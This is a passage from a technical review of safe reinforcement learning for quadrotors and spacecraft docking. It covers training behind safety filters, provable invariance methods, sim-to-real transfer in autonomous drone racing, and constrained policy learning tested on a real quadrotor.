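In 2D docking, the policies trained behind a filter without a penalty did very well with the filter on, but with it off they sped towards the target and usually failed. Penalising the filter's interventions narrowed the gap between results with and without the filter, partly by making results with it worse. In 3D the same penalty worked well, and the policies docked about as often without the filter as with it. On the pendulum, PPO policies trained behind the filter, with or without the penalty, succeeded in every test, whether the filter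 was on or off.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies "sometimes" become dependent on a filter, and that chance partly determines which ones do. Policies trained identically except for the random seed could differ in whether they became dependent.

A drop in success after removing the filter doesn't prove that training behind it caused the problem, though. Policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty showed a similar drop in 2D, docking in 73% of tests with the filter on and 27% with it off. These policies couldn't have learned to rely on a filter, but like those in the table's first row, they were trained without a penalty for speeding.

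Comparing only success rates can also miss a policy's dependence on the filter. PPO policies trained with the explicit simplex filter and no penalty docked in 85% of 2D tests with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with the filter off, they exceeded a speed limit in 155 of the 230 steps of an average attempt.

The type of filter mattered too. With PPO and a penalty for interventions, policies trained behind an explicit simplex filter averaged about one violation per docking attempt once the filter was off. Those trained behind an explicit active set-invariance filter averaged 153 in 2D and 6 in 3D. Hamilton and colleagues think the simplex filter helps because it intervenes only at the last moment, so the learner can explore more states. A badly matched filter can also block the task. In 3D docking, the implicit active set-invariance filter intervened at every step, and the same policies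 docked in 3% of tests with it on, compared with 80% with it off.

### Why a policy comes to depend on its filter

Suppose a drone is close to the floor and its policy commands zero thrust. The filter applies full thrust instead, the drone levels off, and the learner receives a good reward. PPO has to record the policy's command even when the filter overrides it, so the training data show zero thrust near the floor leading to level flight. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes the learner as operating in an environment protected by the filter rather than in the true, unsafe one. A policy that performs very well in the protected environment can crash as soon as the filter is removed.

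The filter also keeps the learner away from states beyond the limit, so the policy has not been trained to recover if it enters one after the filter is removed.

Recording the filter's command, which is the one that produced the result, did not solve the problem for PPO. Policies trained this way almost never docked, with or without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the interventions kept PPO from exploring other options. The method suits SAC better in principle, because SAC can learn from commands that its own policy did not choose, but SAC could not dock in these experiments anyway.

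Across the study, the most effective method was to train without a filter and penalise violations. With PPO, in both docking tasks and for all four filters, policies trained this way averaged 0.9 to 1.3 violating steps per attempt with the filter off. For policies trained behind a filter with a penalty for interventions, the average ranged from 1 to 156. The policies trained without a filter had been penalised for speeding, whereas the filter had mostly stopped the others from speeding. Training without a filter led to more violations during training but the fewest afterwards, and the extra violations did no damage in a simulator. Even so, about one violating step per attempt would fail a hard constraint.

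But the comparison wasn't quite even, because the penalties differed greatly in size. In the docking tasks, the penalty was at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit and 0.001 for each step with an intervention. In 2D docking with the implicit simplex filter, policies trained with the intervention penalty still triggered the filter 108 times per attempt in the final tests. The penalties for that total about 0.11, against a reward of 1 for docking, so the policies had little incentive to stop relying on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work, so training with a filter and a much larger penalty might have done as well as training without a filter.

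Training on a real aircraft often requires a safety filter. When training must be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent when the filter intervenes.

### Quadrotors that kept tracking well without the filter

Results for simulated quadrotors look more encouraging. Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, trained policies with PPO behind a safety layer that limits roll and pitch to 60°. The layer predicts the tilt one step ahead and solves a quadratic program for the smallest correction to the policy's torque. Four of the program's five constraints express the tilt limits. The fifth damps wobbling by requiring a measure of tilt error and rotation speed to fall quickly enough. The problem has three unknowns, one for each axis, so the layer can solve it exactly by checking 26 combinations of active constraints. This method was fast enough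 to run the layer in 4,096 simulated environments at once.

After training, the team switched the layer off. On the training path, the two versions of the method had an average sideways error of 6 to 7 centimetres, compared with 16 for an ordinary PPO policy. On a circle that the policies had never flown in training, the error was about 4 centimetres, compared with 17 for PPO. Cesareo and colleagues report a reduction of 55 to 74%, and the method's errors were almost the same as with the layer on. They conclude that the policies had internalised the limits.

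The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because the paper reports tracking error and return with the layer off, but not how often the drone tilted past 60°. As the docking results showed, a policy can do its task well while breaking its limit for most of the attempt.

The drone sometimes exceeded the tilt limit even with the layer on. With the exact version of the layer, it had no roll violations on the training path when it started on that path. When it started far away, roll reached 100° with the exact version and 72° with a faster approximate one, compared with 117° for ordinary PPO. The solver had found an allowed correction at every step, so the simulated drone must have moved differently from the layer's prediction. One possible reason is that the quadratic program doesn't limit the torque to what the motors can deliver.

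In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) report the opposite result for another simulated quadrotor. They built the filter into the policy as a final layer so that training could account for its corrections. When they removed the layer, the share of safe flights fell from 100% to zero.

A difference between the two tasks probably explains much of this. Yun and colleagues had the drone follow a vertical loop that reached 3.5 metres, under a ceiling of 3 metres. The reward was higher the closer the drone stayed to the loop, so flying through the ceiling increased the reward, and only the layer prevented it. In the CALOS tests, the drone flew a circle with a radius of 1 metre at about 1.8 m/s. This requires a sideways acceleration of about 3.2 m/s², and therefore a tilt of only about 18° if drag is ignored. A policy that follows this circle well does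 not need to tilt anywhere near 60°.

Docking had a similar conflict to the loop, because a faster approach earned the reward sooner. In 2D, policies trained behind the implicit simplex filter without a penalty took 483 steps per attempt with the filter on and 176 with it off. So a policy seems most likely to depend on its filter when the task rewards crossing the limit and no penalty is large enough to offset that reward. Nobody has tested this directly by varying only the conflict and the penalty, and the studies also differ in their filters and measures.

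Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, used a much larger penalty. Their policies choose a command and how long to hold it before the next update, because fewer updates reduce communication and computing. A filter predicts whether the tilt will exceed a threshold and, if so, switches to a simple backup controller at the shortest update interval. Each intervention subtracts 100 points from the reward. A good step earns 2 points for stability, plus a bonus for long intervals, which is at most 16 points in most of the experiments.

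To measure the filter's value, they also trained policies without the filter or its penalty. Without them, the average interval between updates on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane fell from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds, and a measure of sideways drift tripled. The comparison policies had never had a filter, so this shows that the filter and its penalty helped, but not what happens when someone removes a filter after training.

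Their three-dimensional quadrotor provides better evidence on that point. Its policy never triggered the filter in the final tests, even when the team changed the drone's mass by 30% either way or disturbed its thrust, so switching the filter off would have made no difference to those flights. A stronger disturbance could still have pushed the drone to the safety limit.

The filter never intervened in the tests, which was fortunate. According to the team's own linear model, the backup controller is unstable on this quadrotor at the chosen update interval of 0.04 seconds. The team kept that interval deliberately, to see whether the penalty in training would be enough without a valid guarantee. If a filter never intervenes in tests, it may be unnecessary, or the tests may not have shown whether it works.

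Haroon and colleagues also compared the override with using only a penalty, whose size the algorithm adjusted during training. On the planar quadrotor, the best penalty-only policies still had hard violations about 35% of the time, while the override had none by construction. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, both approaches did equally well, with no violations. The planar result seems to conflict with Hamilton's, where penalties without a filter worked best, but the algorithms, penalties and tasks were all different. In particular, the penalty-only policies chose how long to leave the aircraft without a new command, so a bad choice could last much longer.

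### Leaving the filter on

If the filter stays on after training, the policy's dependence on it does no harm, and the main concern is how well the two work together. A policy trained without a filter may keep issuing commands that would cross the limit while the filter keeps correcting them, which produces rapid back-and-forth commands known as chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied this with a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor. Their work included real flights, whereas Hamilton, Cesareo, Yun, Haroon and their colleagues worked only in simulation.

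They used a model predictive safety filter. At every step, the filter searches for sequences of commands that would take the drone to a set of known safe states within a fixed number of steps, without exceeding its limits on the way. The search allows for every modelling error within an assumed range. Among the sequences that qualify, the filter chooses the one closest to what the policy would have done. The drone carries out only the first command, and the filter then searches again.

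They made three changes to training. The filter corrects the learner's commands, so the learner experiences the system that will actually fly. The program also subtracts a penalty for corrections from the reward r:

r − α‖u_π − u‖²,

where u_π is again the policy's command, u the filtered one, and α now sets the size of the penalty. A large correction costs more than a small one, so the learner gets some indication of how unsafe its command was before any violation happens. Finally, each training flight starts from a state that the filter can certify, not just from any state within the limits.

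Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the policies in simulation, then flew them on the real drone with the filter on. A policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly because it interacted with the filter in unexpected ways. Training with the filter made flight smoother and more accurate. They also report faster learning and no violations during training. They acknowledge that a policy trained with the filter might perform badly without it, but they designed and tested the two as a single system, so their flights don't show what would happen if the filter were removed.

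*Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) describes a similar choice for a Crazyflie 2.1 flying a figure of eight. Adding the filter only after training makes learning quicker and more likely to succeed. Using it both during and after training takes longer but keeps the training safe. Safety during training matters little in itself for a policy that learns entirely in a simulator, so the case for training with the filter depends mostly on how well the policy and filter work together afterwards.

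When Yun and colleagues added their safety layer only after training, every simulated flight was still safe, but tracking was 41 to 45% worse than when the policy had trained with the layer.

### Guarantees for every policy the learner can produce

Some recent methods deliberately make the policy depend on the safety filter. They restrict the learner so that every policy it can produce is safe, including the random initial policy. A single proof then covers both training and deployment, provided the aircraft behaves like the model in the proof.

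Yun and colleagues do this with a learned backup policy. They start from a small set of states near an equilibrium, such as level flight, in which a simple linear controller provably keeps the drone. They then train a neural network to bring the drone into this base set from elsewhere. The network's score is

β^N if the drone arrives safely after N steps, and 0 if it does not,

where β is slightly below 1. With β = 0.99, a safe arrival after 20 steps scores 0.82 and one after 50 steps scores 0.61, so the network learns to recover quickly.

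The control-invariant set consists of every state from which this backup, in simulation, reaches the base set within a fixed time without crossing a limit. The network does not have to be proven safe, because a state counts as safe only if the simulated recovery from it works. A badly trained backup would shrink the set without adding unsafe states. With the learned backup, the drone could recover from 84% of relevant states, compared with 60% for a conventional controller. Close to the ceiling, the share rose from 36% to 69%.

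Yun and colleagues then train a second network to fly the task. Its final layer solves a quadratic program to replace each command with the nearest one that keeps a recovery available. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the second network's parameters, so it holds before, during and after training. Removing the layer was so damaging because the layer provided all of the safety and the network had learned to fly with it.

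In the loop task, they trained ten policies with the projection layer and tested each in 1,000 simulated flights. None broke the ceiling. The typical position error was 0.59 metres, against 1.34 with the conventional backup. Policies trained with no filter but a heavy penalty for violations were safe in 99.9% of flights, and their worst overshoot was 4 millimetres, but their position error was 1.14 metres, almost twice as large as with the projection layer. A 99.9% safety rate would be good enough for many purposes, but the projection layer gave both a guarantee and better tracking.

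The proof requires a known, deterministic model of the drone. Yun and colleagues have not yet extended the proof to uncertain dynamics or tested the method on a real drone. Their 10,000 simulated flights without a violation used the same model as the layer, so they mainly test whether the program implements the proof correctly. They can't show how well the layer would work in wind, with a worn propeller or with a wrong estimate of the drone's speed.

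Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, restrict the learner even more. It chooses from a list of conventional feedback controllers instead of commanding the motors directly. The controllers differ in how strongly they react to errors, and the team has shown each one to be stable. The learner can explore by choosing at random, and its choices affect how well the drone flies but are not supposed to affect safety.

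The team tested this with a simulated quadrotor that had to fly to a new position and hover. They compared the trained policy with two partly random versions of it and a fully random policy. No policy broke a limit in its 40 flights. The fully random policy flew less efficiently and switched controllers an average of 987 times per flight, compared with 27 for the trained policy. By the rule of three, 40 flights without a violation only bound each policy's violation rate at about 7.5%, so the evidence for safety comes mostly from the proof.

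That proof has a gap because it treats each controller separately. Switching between controllers can make an aircraft unstable even if each is stable on its own, since one may briefly increase an error that another then amplifies. The method also kept each chosen controller active for a minimum time, which helps in practice, but the proof does not account for it.

A later paper by the same group, *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), closes the gap by requiring one measure of error to work for every controller on the list. The measure is a Lyapunov function, which behaves somewhat like energy in a system with friction:

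V(z) = zᵀPz,

where z contains the drone's errors in position, speed and other quantities, and P is a fixed matrix that sets their weights. For every controller on the list, the team proves that

dV/dt ≤ −a‖z‖² + b r²,

where a and b are positive constants and r is a bound on how abruptly the planned path changes. When the errors are large enough, the first term outweighs the second and V has to fall. The team then picks a value ρ at which this is always true, small enough that every state with V ≤ ρ also respects the limits on the errors. A drone that starts inside this region can't leave it. Since V is the same for all controllers, switching doesn't change its value, and the learner may switch whenever it likes.

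The list contained 81 controllers. V never exceeded ρ in 700 simulated flights, some with random switching, that started at various distances from the edge of the region. The team also made a second list of 81 controllers with a wider range of settings. Each controller on it was stable, but that was not enough for the proof, because the same calculation produced no common measure for them.

Learning reduced the typical hovering error only slightly, from 1.3 centimetres with a single fixed controller from the middle of the list to 1.1 with the trained policy. There may not be much to learn when every available choice is a cautious, conventional controller.

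The team also tested conditions that the proof excludes. With the drone's sensor readings delayed by 60 milliseconds, the policies using the certified list stayed safe in every simulated flight, compared with only 2% for those using the other list. The other list included more aggressive controllers, which generally tolerate delay less well, so the common measure may not fully explain the difference. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, neither the learned policies nor the fixed controller stayed safe in any flight.

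## Racing drones trained in simulation and flown in real air

A safety proof holds only while the aircraft behaves like the model in the proof, and simple models are least accurate when quadrotors fly fast. Drone racing is therefore a hard test of sim-to-real transfer, in which a policy trained in a simulator flies a real aircraft. Racing teams train by trial and error in simulation, so nearly all the crashes happen there. They then fly the policy through narrow gates at up to 100 km/h, without further training or a safety filter.

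### How Swift learned to race

Swift was the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes its policy as a neural network with two layers of 128 units each. The network receives 31 numbers covering the drone's estimated position, velocity and attitude, the corners of the next gate, and the previous command. It returns a total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands that human pilots give. A conventional controller on the drone converts these into motor commands.

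Training began in a simulator, with 100 drones flying in parallel. The reward at each step was

r = r_prog + r_perc + r_cmd − r_crash.

The drone earned reward for getting closer to the next gate (r_prog), keeping that gate in the camera's view (r_perc), and giving smooth commands (r_cmd). Hitting a gate or the ground, or leaving a box around the track, brought a 5-point penalty and ended the episode, so the drone also lost any reward from the rest of the flight. Training took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation. An episode lasted at most 1,500 steps, so the policy made at least 67,000 practice flights. Kaufmann and colleagues don't report how many ended in a crash.

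The team then flew this first policy on the real drone for three full runs, about 50 seconds in all. A motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with external cameras, supplied the drone's position to the policy. The drone also recorded its own sensor readings so the team could compare them with its true position.

The team used these recordings to fit two residual models, which predict the difference between the simulator and reality. The dynamics model corrects the simulated acceleration. For any state and thrust command, it finds the five most similar moments in the recordings and averages the simulator's errors at those moments. The perception model uses Gaussian processes to generate a new, plausible pattern of drift in the drone's position estimate for each simulated flight. The team chose different methods because the dynamics errors mostly repeated from run to run, while the perception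 errors were largely random.

Another 20 million training steps in the corrected simulator, roughly ten minutes at the same rate, produced the final policy. It flew with fixed parameters and used only the drone's own sensors. In simulation, a second round of data collection and fine-tuning changed the lap time by about 0.02 seconds and the distance from the gate centres by about 9 centimetres. The team calls these changes negligible, although 9 centimetres could matter when a drone passes close to the edge of a gate.

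Swift relied on more real data than the fifty seconds used for fine-tuning. Before that step, the simulator had a model of aerodynamic forces fitted to flights on the same track, a model of the battery, and a copy of the onboard controller that predicted motor commands to within 1%.

To test the value of the residual models, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with three alternatives: a policy trained in a simple simulator, a policy trained with random variations in that simulator, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. All three alternatives completed the track under ideal conditions. None completed a lap once the team made either the aerodynamics or the sensing more realistic, while Swift succeeded in every setting. The comparison favoured Swift because it had real data to learn from. When the team gave the others the same model of sensor noise,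 they got further, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

### Fifteen wins and ten losses

The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. The track had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and the first drone to complete three laps won. The human champions had a week to practise.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
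| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time. It lost ten races, four after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

At least eight of the 25 races, or 32%, included a deployment violation. The number may be higher, because Kaufmann and colleagues don't say whether Swift touched anything in the races it won. Swift also flew 483 timed laps over the week, but they didn't publish a count of crashes.

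The four collisions with opponents are easy to explain because the policy had no information about the other drone. The gate collisions are harder to explain because the policy had been penalised for hitting gates in simulation. With four in 25 races, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 36%.

Part of the reason may be that a penalty discourages crashing without forbidding it. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained racing policies with a simple reward of one point per metre of progress, minus ten for a crash and a small penalty for fast rotation. A good 12-second flight of their smaller drone earned about 78 points in simulation. A crash halfway through would lose 39 points of progress plus the ten-point penalty. Ignoring discounting, an extra 1% chance of such a crash therefore raises the expected reward if it gains the drone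 more than half a metre over the flight. Swift's reward has the same form. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it made Swift push for the fastest expected time whatever the opponent was doing, so it may have risked too much when it was ahead. Neither team set an explicit limit on violations or proved a bound on the simulator's error.

### What simulators leave out at speed

Many simulators calculate a propeller's thrust T from its speed of rotation Ω alone:

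T = cΩ²,

where c is a constant measured on a test stand. Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroBEM*, explain that this works near hover and gets worse with speed, because it ignores the motion of the propeller through the air.

The formula also omits drag. For quadrotors, most drag comes from the spinning propellers, and it grows with both propeller speed and airspeed. Suppose drag decelerates a drone by 5 m/s². To hold its speed in level flight, the drone has to tilt by 27° and produce 12% more thrust than in a hover. If its tilt limit is 25°, it breaks the limit just by maintaining its speed. If the policy tilts the drone but doesn't add the thrust, the drone sinks.

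A fast drone leans forward, so some of the oncoming air flows down through its propellers. The blades then meet the air at a shallower angle and produce less lift at the same rotation speed. If the simulator omits this effect, the simulated drone may hold its height through a fast straight while the real one drops towards a minimum altitude.

Air from one propeller can also flow into another or strike the frame, producing uneven forces that turn the drone. A policy trained without these forces may overshoot a bank angle or use up the motor power it needs for the next turn. Bauersfeld and colleagues observed that tracking errors in aggressive manoeuvres were repeatable, and attributed them to unmeasured airflow. A drone might therefore make nearly the same mistake at the same corner on every lap, and many clean laps of one track would be little evidence of how it would fly another.

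Close to the ground, the air beneath a drone adds thrust and tends to level the drone. A drone whose policy was trained without this ground effect might float too high for a low gate, or turn too widely because it resists tilting. *Ground-Effect-Aware Modeling and Control for Multicopters* (2025) includes both effects and a change in drag, but its model comes mainly from static tests, and its flights stayed below about 4 m/s, several times slower than racing drones fly. *Nested Power Models for Multirotor Propulsion* (2026) points out that similar disturbances arise near walls and structures, so they matter for inspection drones even at low speed.

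Battery sag can reduce a drone's thrust when it needs thrust most. Voltage falls gradually during a flight and drops further whenever the motors work hard. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, simulated batteries that started between 3.45 and 4.20 volts. If rotor speed were proportional to voltage, maximum thrust would be about a third lower at 3.45 volts than at 4.20. In gentle flight, onboard software compensates by driving the motors harder, but it can't once a motor reaches its limit. In a sharp turn, one motor may reach its limit early. The software on their drone then turns down all four motors to preserve the turn, which lowers total thrust.

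Swift's drone could produce 4.1 times its own weight in thrust. If it is descending at 10 m/s and applies full thrust straight up, it stops descending after 1.64 metres, ignoring drag. With 15% less thrust, it needs 2.05 metres. The extra 41 centimetres is over half the distance from the centre of a 1.5-metre gate to its edge.

### What the remedies gain and cost

One remedy is to measure the aircraft more thoroughly. Bauersfeld and colleagues combined a physical model that adds up the forces along each blade with a neural network that predicts the physical model's remaining error. They fitted the combined model to 96 flights, or 75 minutes of data, at speeds up to 65 km/h in one of the world's largest motion-capture halls. Its prediction errors were about half those of earlier models. Detailed airflow simulations can also be very accurate, but they take hours on a computing cluster to simulate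 a few seconds of flight, which is far too slow for training that takes millions of steps.

Designers can also give the policy a measurement during flight. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues gave theirs the battery voltage and raised the limit on its thrust commands. On a 38-gram drone, these two changes cut the time for 20 laps from 106.2 to 95.2 seconds. Most of the gain came from the higher limit. The voltage reading reduced race time by 4.5% and tracking error by 15% compared with a policy that had the same limit but no reading.

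Domain randomisation needs less knowledge of the aircraft. The designer varies the simulator's parameters between practice flights, so the policy has to work for a range of slightly different drones. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) applied the idea to vision by varying the lighting, the background and the gates' appearance. Ferede and colleagues varied thrust, drag and motor response, and measured how much variation was useful. The table shows their results for a drone with 3-inch propellers. Each policy made three real flights of up to 12 seconds, and the team repeated each flight in the simulator from the same starting point.

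| Variation in training | Crashes per 1,000 simulated flights | Gates passed, simulator | Gates passed, real flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 46 | 5, 5, 7 |
| ±10% | 3 | 46 | 39, 39, 38 |
| ±20% | 0 | 43 | 36, 35, 35 |
| ±30% | 0 | 41 | 37, 37, 37 |
| Wide enough for two drones | 54 | 42 | 31, 31, 31 |

The policy trained without variation was one of the two fastest in simulation and crashed in only 0.6% of simulated flights, but it failed in all three real ones. Training with 10% variation was enough to prevent these failures and barely reduced simulated speed. The team also let the battery run down over each set of three flights, and the 10% policy lost only one gate as a result. However, three flights are too few to estimate a crash rate.

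The last row is for a general policy that can also fly a larger drone, with 5-inch propellers and roughly twice the thrust-to-weight ratio. Policies trained for only one of the two drones crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated flights on the other. The general policy flew both real drones, but on the smaller one it passed about a fifth fewer gates than the best specialised policy.

*RAPTOR* (2025) extends the idea to many kinds of quadrotor. Its single policy took over a drone already moving at 4.5 m/s, flew with four mismatched propellers, and recovered after someone poked the drone past 90° of tilt. It also kept several drones stable in one another's turbulent air. In one recovery the drone lost altitude, which would be a violation for a drone flying near its minimum height.

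Randomisation worked for Ferede and colleagues but failed in Kaufmann's simulated comparison. A likely reason is that varying a model's parameters can't add a force the model lacks. Kaufmann's randomised policy started from idealised dynamics, whereas Ferede and colleagues varied a model that included drag and that they had fitted to each drone.

Residual models supply such missing forces, and Swift's needed only 50 seconds of extra flying. But they required motion capture, and the corrections depended on the drone, track and sensors, so a new course would need new data. The first policy also has to fly well enough to collect that data without wrecking the drone.

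The remaining option is to keep learning in the air, as Pan and colleagues' quadrotor did to adapt to a fan and an added weight. In simulation, they compared their method with a policy that had trained for about two hours with random pushes of up to 1 m/s² along each axis. Under pushes within that range, the randomised policy hovered as well as the adapting one and followed a circle more accurately, with an error of 4 centimetres against the adapting policy's 13.5. Under pushes of 2 m/s², the randomised policy crashed on both the circle and a figure of eight, while the adapting policy stayed in the air with average errors of 35 and 14 centimetres respectively.

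Adaptation therefore helps most with conditions that nobody anticipated, but it is slow by racing standards. In the five seconds between updates, a racing drone at 20 m/s covers 100 metres, more than a lap of Swift's track. The method might correct the drone's flight on a later lap, but not in time for the next corner. The method also relied on motion capture.

### Racing in Abu Dhabi

In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held a competition outside the laboratory. Every team flew the same type of drone, with one camera and a motion sensor, around two laps of an 11-gate course. The organisers banned motion capture, so no team could fit residuals the way Kaufmann's team had.

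The winning system, described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), came from Delft University of Technology. The team varied the simulator's parameters by up to 55% and trained with a stricter limit than the real one. The real gates had 1.5-metre openings, but most of the simulated ones were only 40 to 55 centimetres wide. Part of this margin allowed for the drone's size, since the simulator treated the drone as a single point.

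The drone reached 28 m/s and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its fastest time was 16.56 seconds. It finished the quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and the semi-final in 16.59. The results list no times for its opponents in those two rounds, or for either the drone or the human in the final, so apparently neither finalist completed the course.

Bahnam and colleagues trained six policies for the event and named each after its best time. The slow M23 succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights (88.4%), and most of the five failures were due to hardware or development problems. The faster M17, which won the main time trial, succeeded in five of seven flights. Bahnam and colleagues don't give a real-flight success rate for M16, which flew the semi-final and final.

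M17's two crashes came from faulty sensing. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and the drone lost track of its position. The team then programmed it to ignore the accelerometer whenever the readings differed too much from the model's prediction. The next three flights succeeded, although a policy with a 50% crash rate would also succeed three times in a row one time in eight. A badly placed camera cable caused two more crashes. In one of these flights, the cable corrupted 75% of the images, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image before it hit a gate.

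Real completion times closely matched the simulated averages, but the simulator predicted crash rates poorly because it did not accurately represent errors in the vision system. On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes exceeded the 30% variation used for testing, and the drone still finished. For this drone, the better-documented danger was therefore a wrong estimate of its position, which a more accurate aerodynamic model alone would not have fixed.

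A human, MinChan Kim, won the next championship in January 2026, beating a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four. In the institute's own report, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Dajani (2026) calls the drone's crashes "rare but costly". In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. A researcher on the team said that Kim had an advantage because he could continue after a fall. Swift also could not recover from crashes in 2022, since every crash in training ended the episode.

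Other drones also remained a problem. Kim complained of "dirty air" behind his opponent, and the researcher said a nearby drone could disturb their drone's sensors enough to make it lose control. In a race between four autonomous drones, two clipped gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course, and only one finished. The Delft drone had crashed into a competitor in the equivalent 2025 race because it could not detect other drones.

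A2RL reports that the fastest autonomous lap of the 2026 event took 12.032 seconds, ahead of Delft's 12.832. Its chief organiser says the teams showed "greater stability and consistency" than in the first season, but A2RL published no crash rates that would support this comparison between seasons.

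## A safety limit learned in simulation and tested on a real quadrotor

The racing teams penalized crashes but set no explicit limit on them. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to keep a score for closeness to obstacles below an explicit limit of 0.35. They then flew it on a real quadrotor without further training and computed the same score from the flights, so the score can be compared with the limit before and after transfer.

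The quadrotor flew at up to 1 m/s, which is slow by racing standards. It had to reach a target in a room with four vertical cylinders, each 0.7 metres in radius. The policy received the exact position and size of every cylinder, so the experiment tested control but not vision.

### How the limit enters the training

Let θ stand for the network's parameters and J(θ) for the cost of flying badly, which here means the wrong speed, fast rotation or jerky commands. The limit is C(θ) ≤ d, where C is the closeness score and d = 0.35. Tan and colleagues combine the two in

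L(θ, λ) = J(θ) + λ (C(θ) − d),

where λ is the weight on the limit. Each round of training then makes two updates:

- θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ, λ)
- λ ← max(0, λ + 0.05 (C(θ) − d))

The first, the primal update, moves the parameters a small step of size η in the direction that reduces L fastest. The simulator is differentiable, like the one Pan and colleagues used, so the program can calculate it directly. The second, the dual update, adjusts the weight λ, which rises by 0.01 if C is 0.55 and falls by 0.005 if C is 0.25.

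The closeness score starts from a cost for each time step. Let h be the distance in metres from the quadrotor's centre of mass to the nearest cylinder's surface, negative inside the cylinder. Apart from some smoothing at the surface, the cost is

c = e^(−4h) outside a cylinder, and c = 1 + tanh(−h) inside.

The cost of a step is 0.14 at half a metre from the surface, 0.35 at 26 centimetres, and about 1 at the surface, and it is capped at 2. Without that cap, deep collisions raised λ sharply while clean flights barely lowered it, so λ kept growing throughout training.

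A sum or average of these costs would hide a brief collision in a long flight. The maximum would catch it, but only the worst step would then guide the learning. Tan and colleagues use a compromise called log-mean-exp:

C_flight = (1/20) ln[ (1/T) Σₜ e^(20cₜ) ],

where T is the number of steps. Suppose a flight has 299 steps that cost 0.1 and one that costs 1. The average is 0.10, the maximum is 1, and the log-mean-exp is 0.71. In tests on simulated flights, this score separated collisions from clean flights almost perfectly, while the sum of costs did so poorly. A flight that scores exactly 0.35 comes within 26 centimetres of a cylinder at some point, and may come as close as 11 if it does so only briefly.

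The program also applies the same formula across the 256 flights of a training batch, with 5 in place of 20, which brings the result closer to an average. In principle, a batch could meet the limit even if one flight passed 40 centimetres inside a cylinder, provided the others stayed well clear. The limit is therefore stricter than an expected constraint but is not a hard one.

Tan and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training keeps returning to policies that meet the limit to within any chosen tolerance. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the last policy is one of them. It also assumes step sizes that shrink towards zero, but the team used practical settings for a finite training run.

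### The limit in simulation and in flight

The team first tested the policy on 10,240 new flights in the training simulator and compared it with B2N, an earlier method that uses a fixed collision penalty, and with policies trained with a fixed λ.

| Training method | Collisions | Reached the target | Closeness score | Cost of flying badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ fixed at 4 | 99.2% | 100% | 1.12 | 0.34 |
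| λ fixed at 16 | 8.7% | 67.9% | 0.45 | 6.76 |
| λ fixed at 32 | 0.3% | 19.4% | 0.50 | 12.05 |
| B2N | 0% | 100% | 0.02 | 1.70 |
| λ adjusted during training | 0.44% | 100% | 0.57 | 1.17 |

No fixed λ in the table gave a policy that was both safe and useful, but adjusting λ during training did. The adjusted λ ended at 2.29, lower than the fixed value that led to almost constant collisions, so how λ changed must have mattered as well as its final value. B2N was safer than the new method on every measure in this test, but flew less well. With eight cylinders and gaps as narrow as half a metre, B2N reached the target in 58.3% of 2,112 flights, compared with 99.0% for the new method. But in the worst 5% of the new method's flights there, the centre of mass went at least 19 centimetres into a cylinder.

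The next test used Gazebo, a more detailed robot simulator, with the autopilot software PX4. The team then flew a real quadrotor, with motion capture supplying its position.

| Stage | Flights | Closeness score (limit 0.35) | Entered a cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator, main test | 10,240 | 0.571 | 0.44% of flights |
| Training simulator, Gazebo cases | 100 | 0.669 | 0.1 mm deep on average |
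| Gazebo with PX4 | 100 | 0.863 | 19 mm on average, 97 mm at worst |
| Real quadrotor, 10% of the Gazebo cases | about 10 | 0.836 | none |
| Real quadrotor, circuit | 12 legs | not reported | 1 leg, up to 8 cm |

The team measured the policy's safety score in flight, and it exceeded the specified limit. The average score was above 0.35 at every stage for which they report one, including the first. One likely reason is that every test route had an obstacle in the way, while training routes did not have to. On the real quadrotor, the score was more than twice the limit. Tan and colleagues still describe these flights as collision-free, because the centre of mass never entered a cylinder.

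A flight that scores 0.836 brings the centre of mass within about 4 centimetres of a cylinder. Most quadrotors have arms longer than that, so the propellers would probably have hit a real cylinder of that size. The cylinders in the experiment were virtual, and the physical obstacles that represented them did not match their shape exactly.

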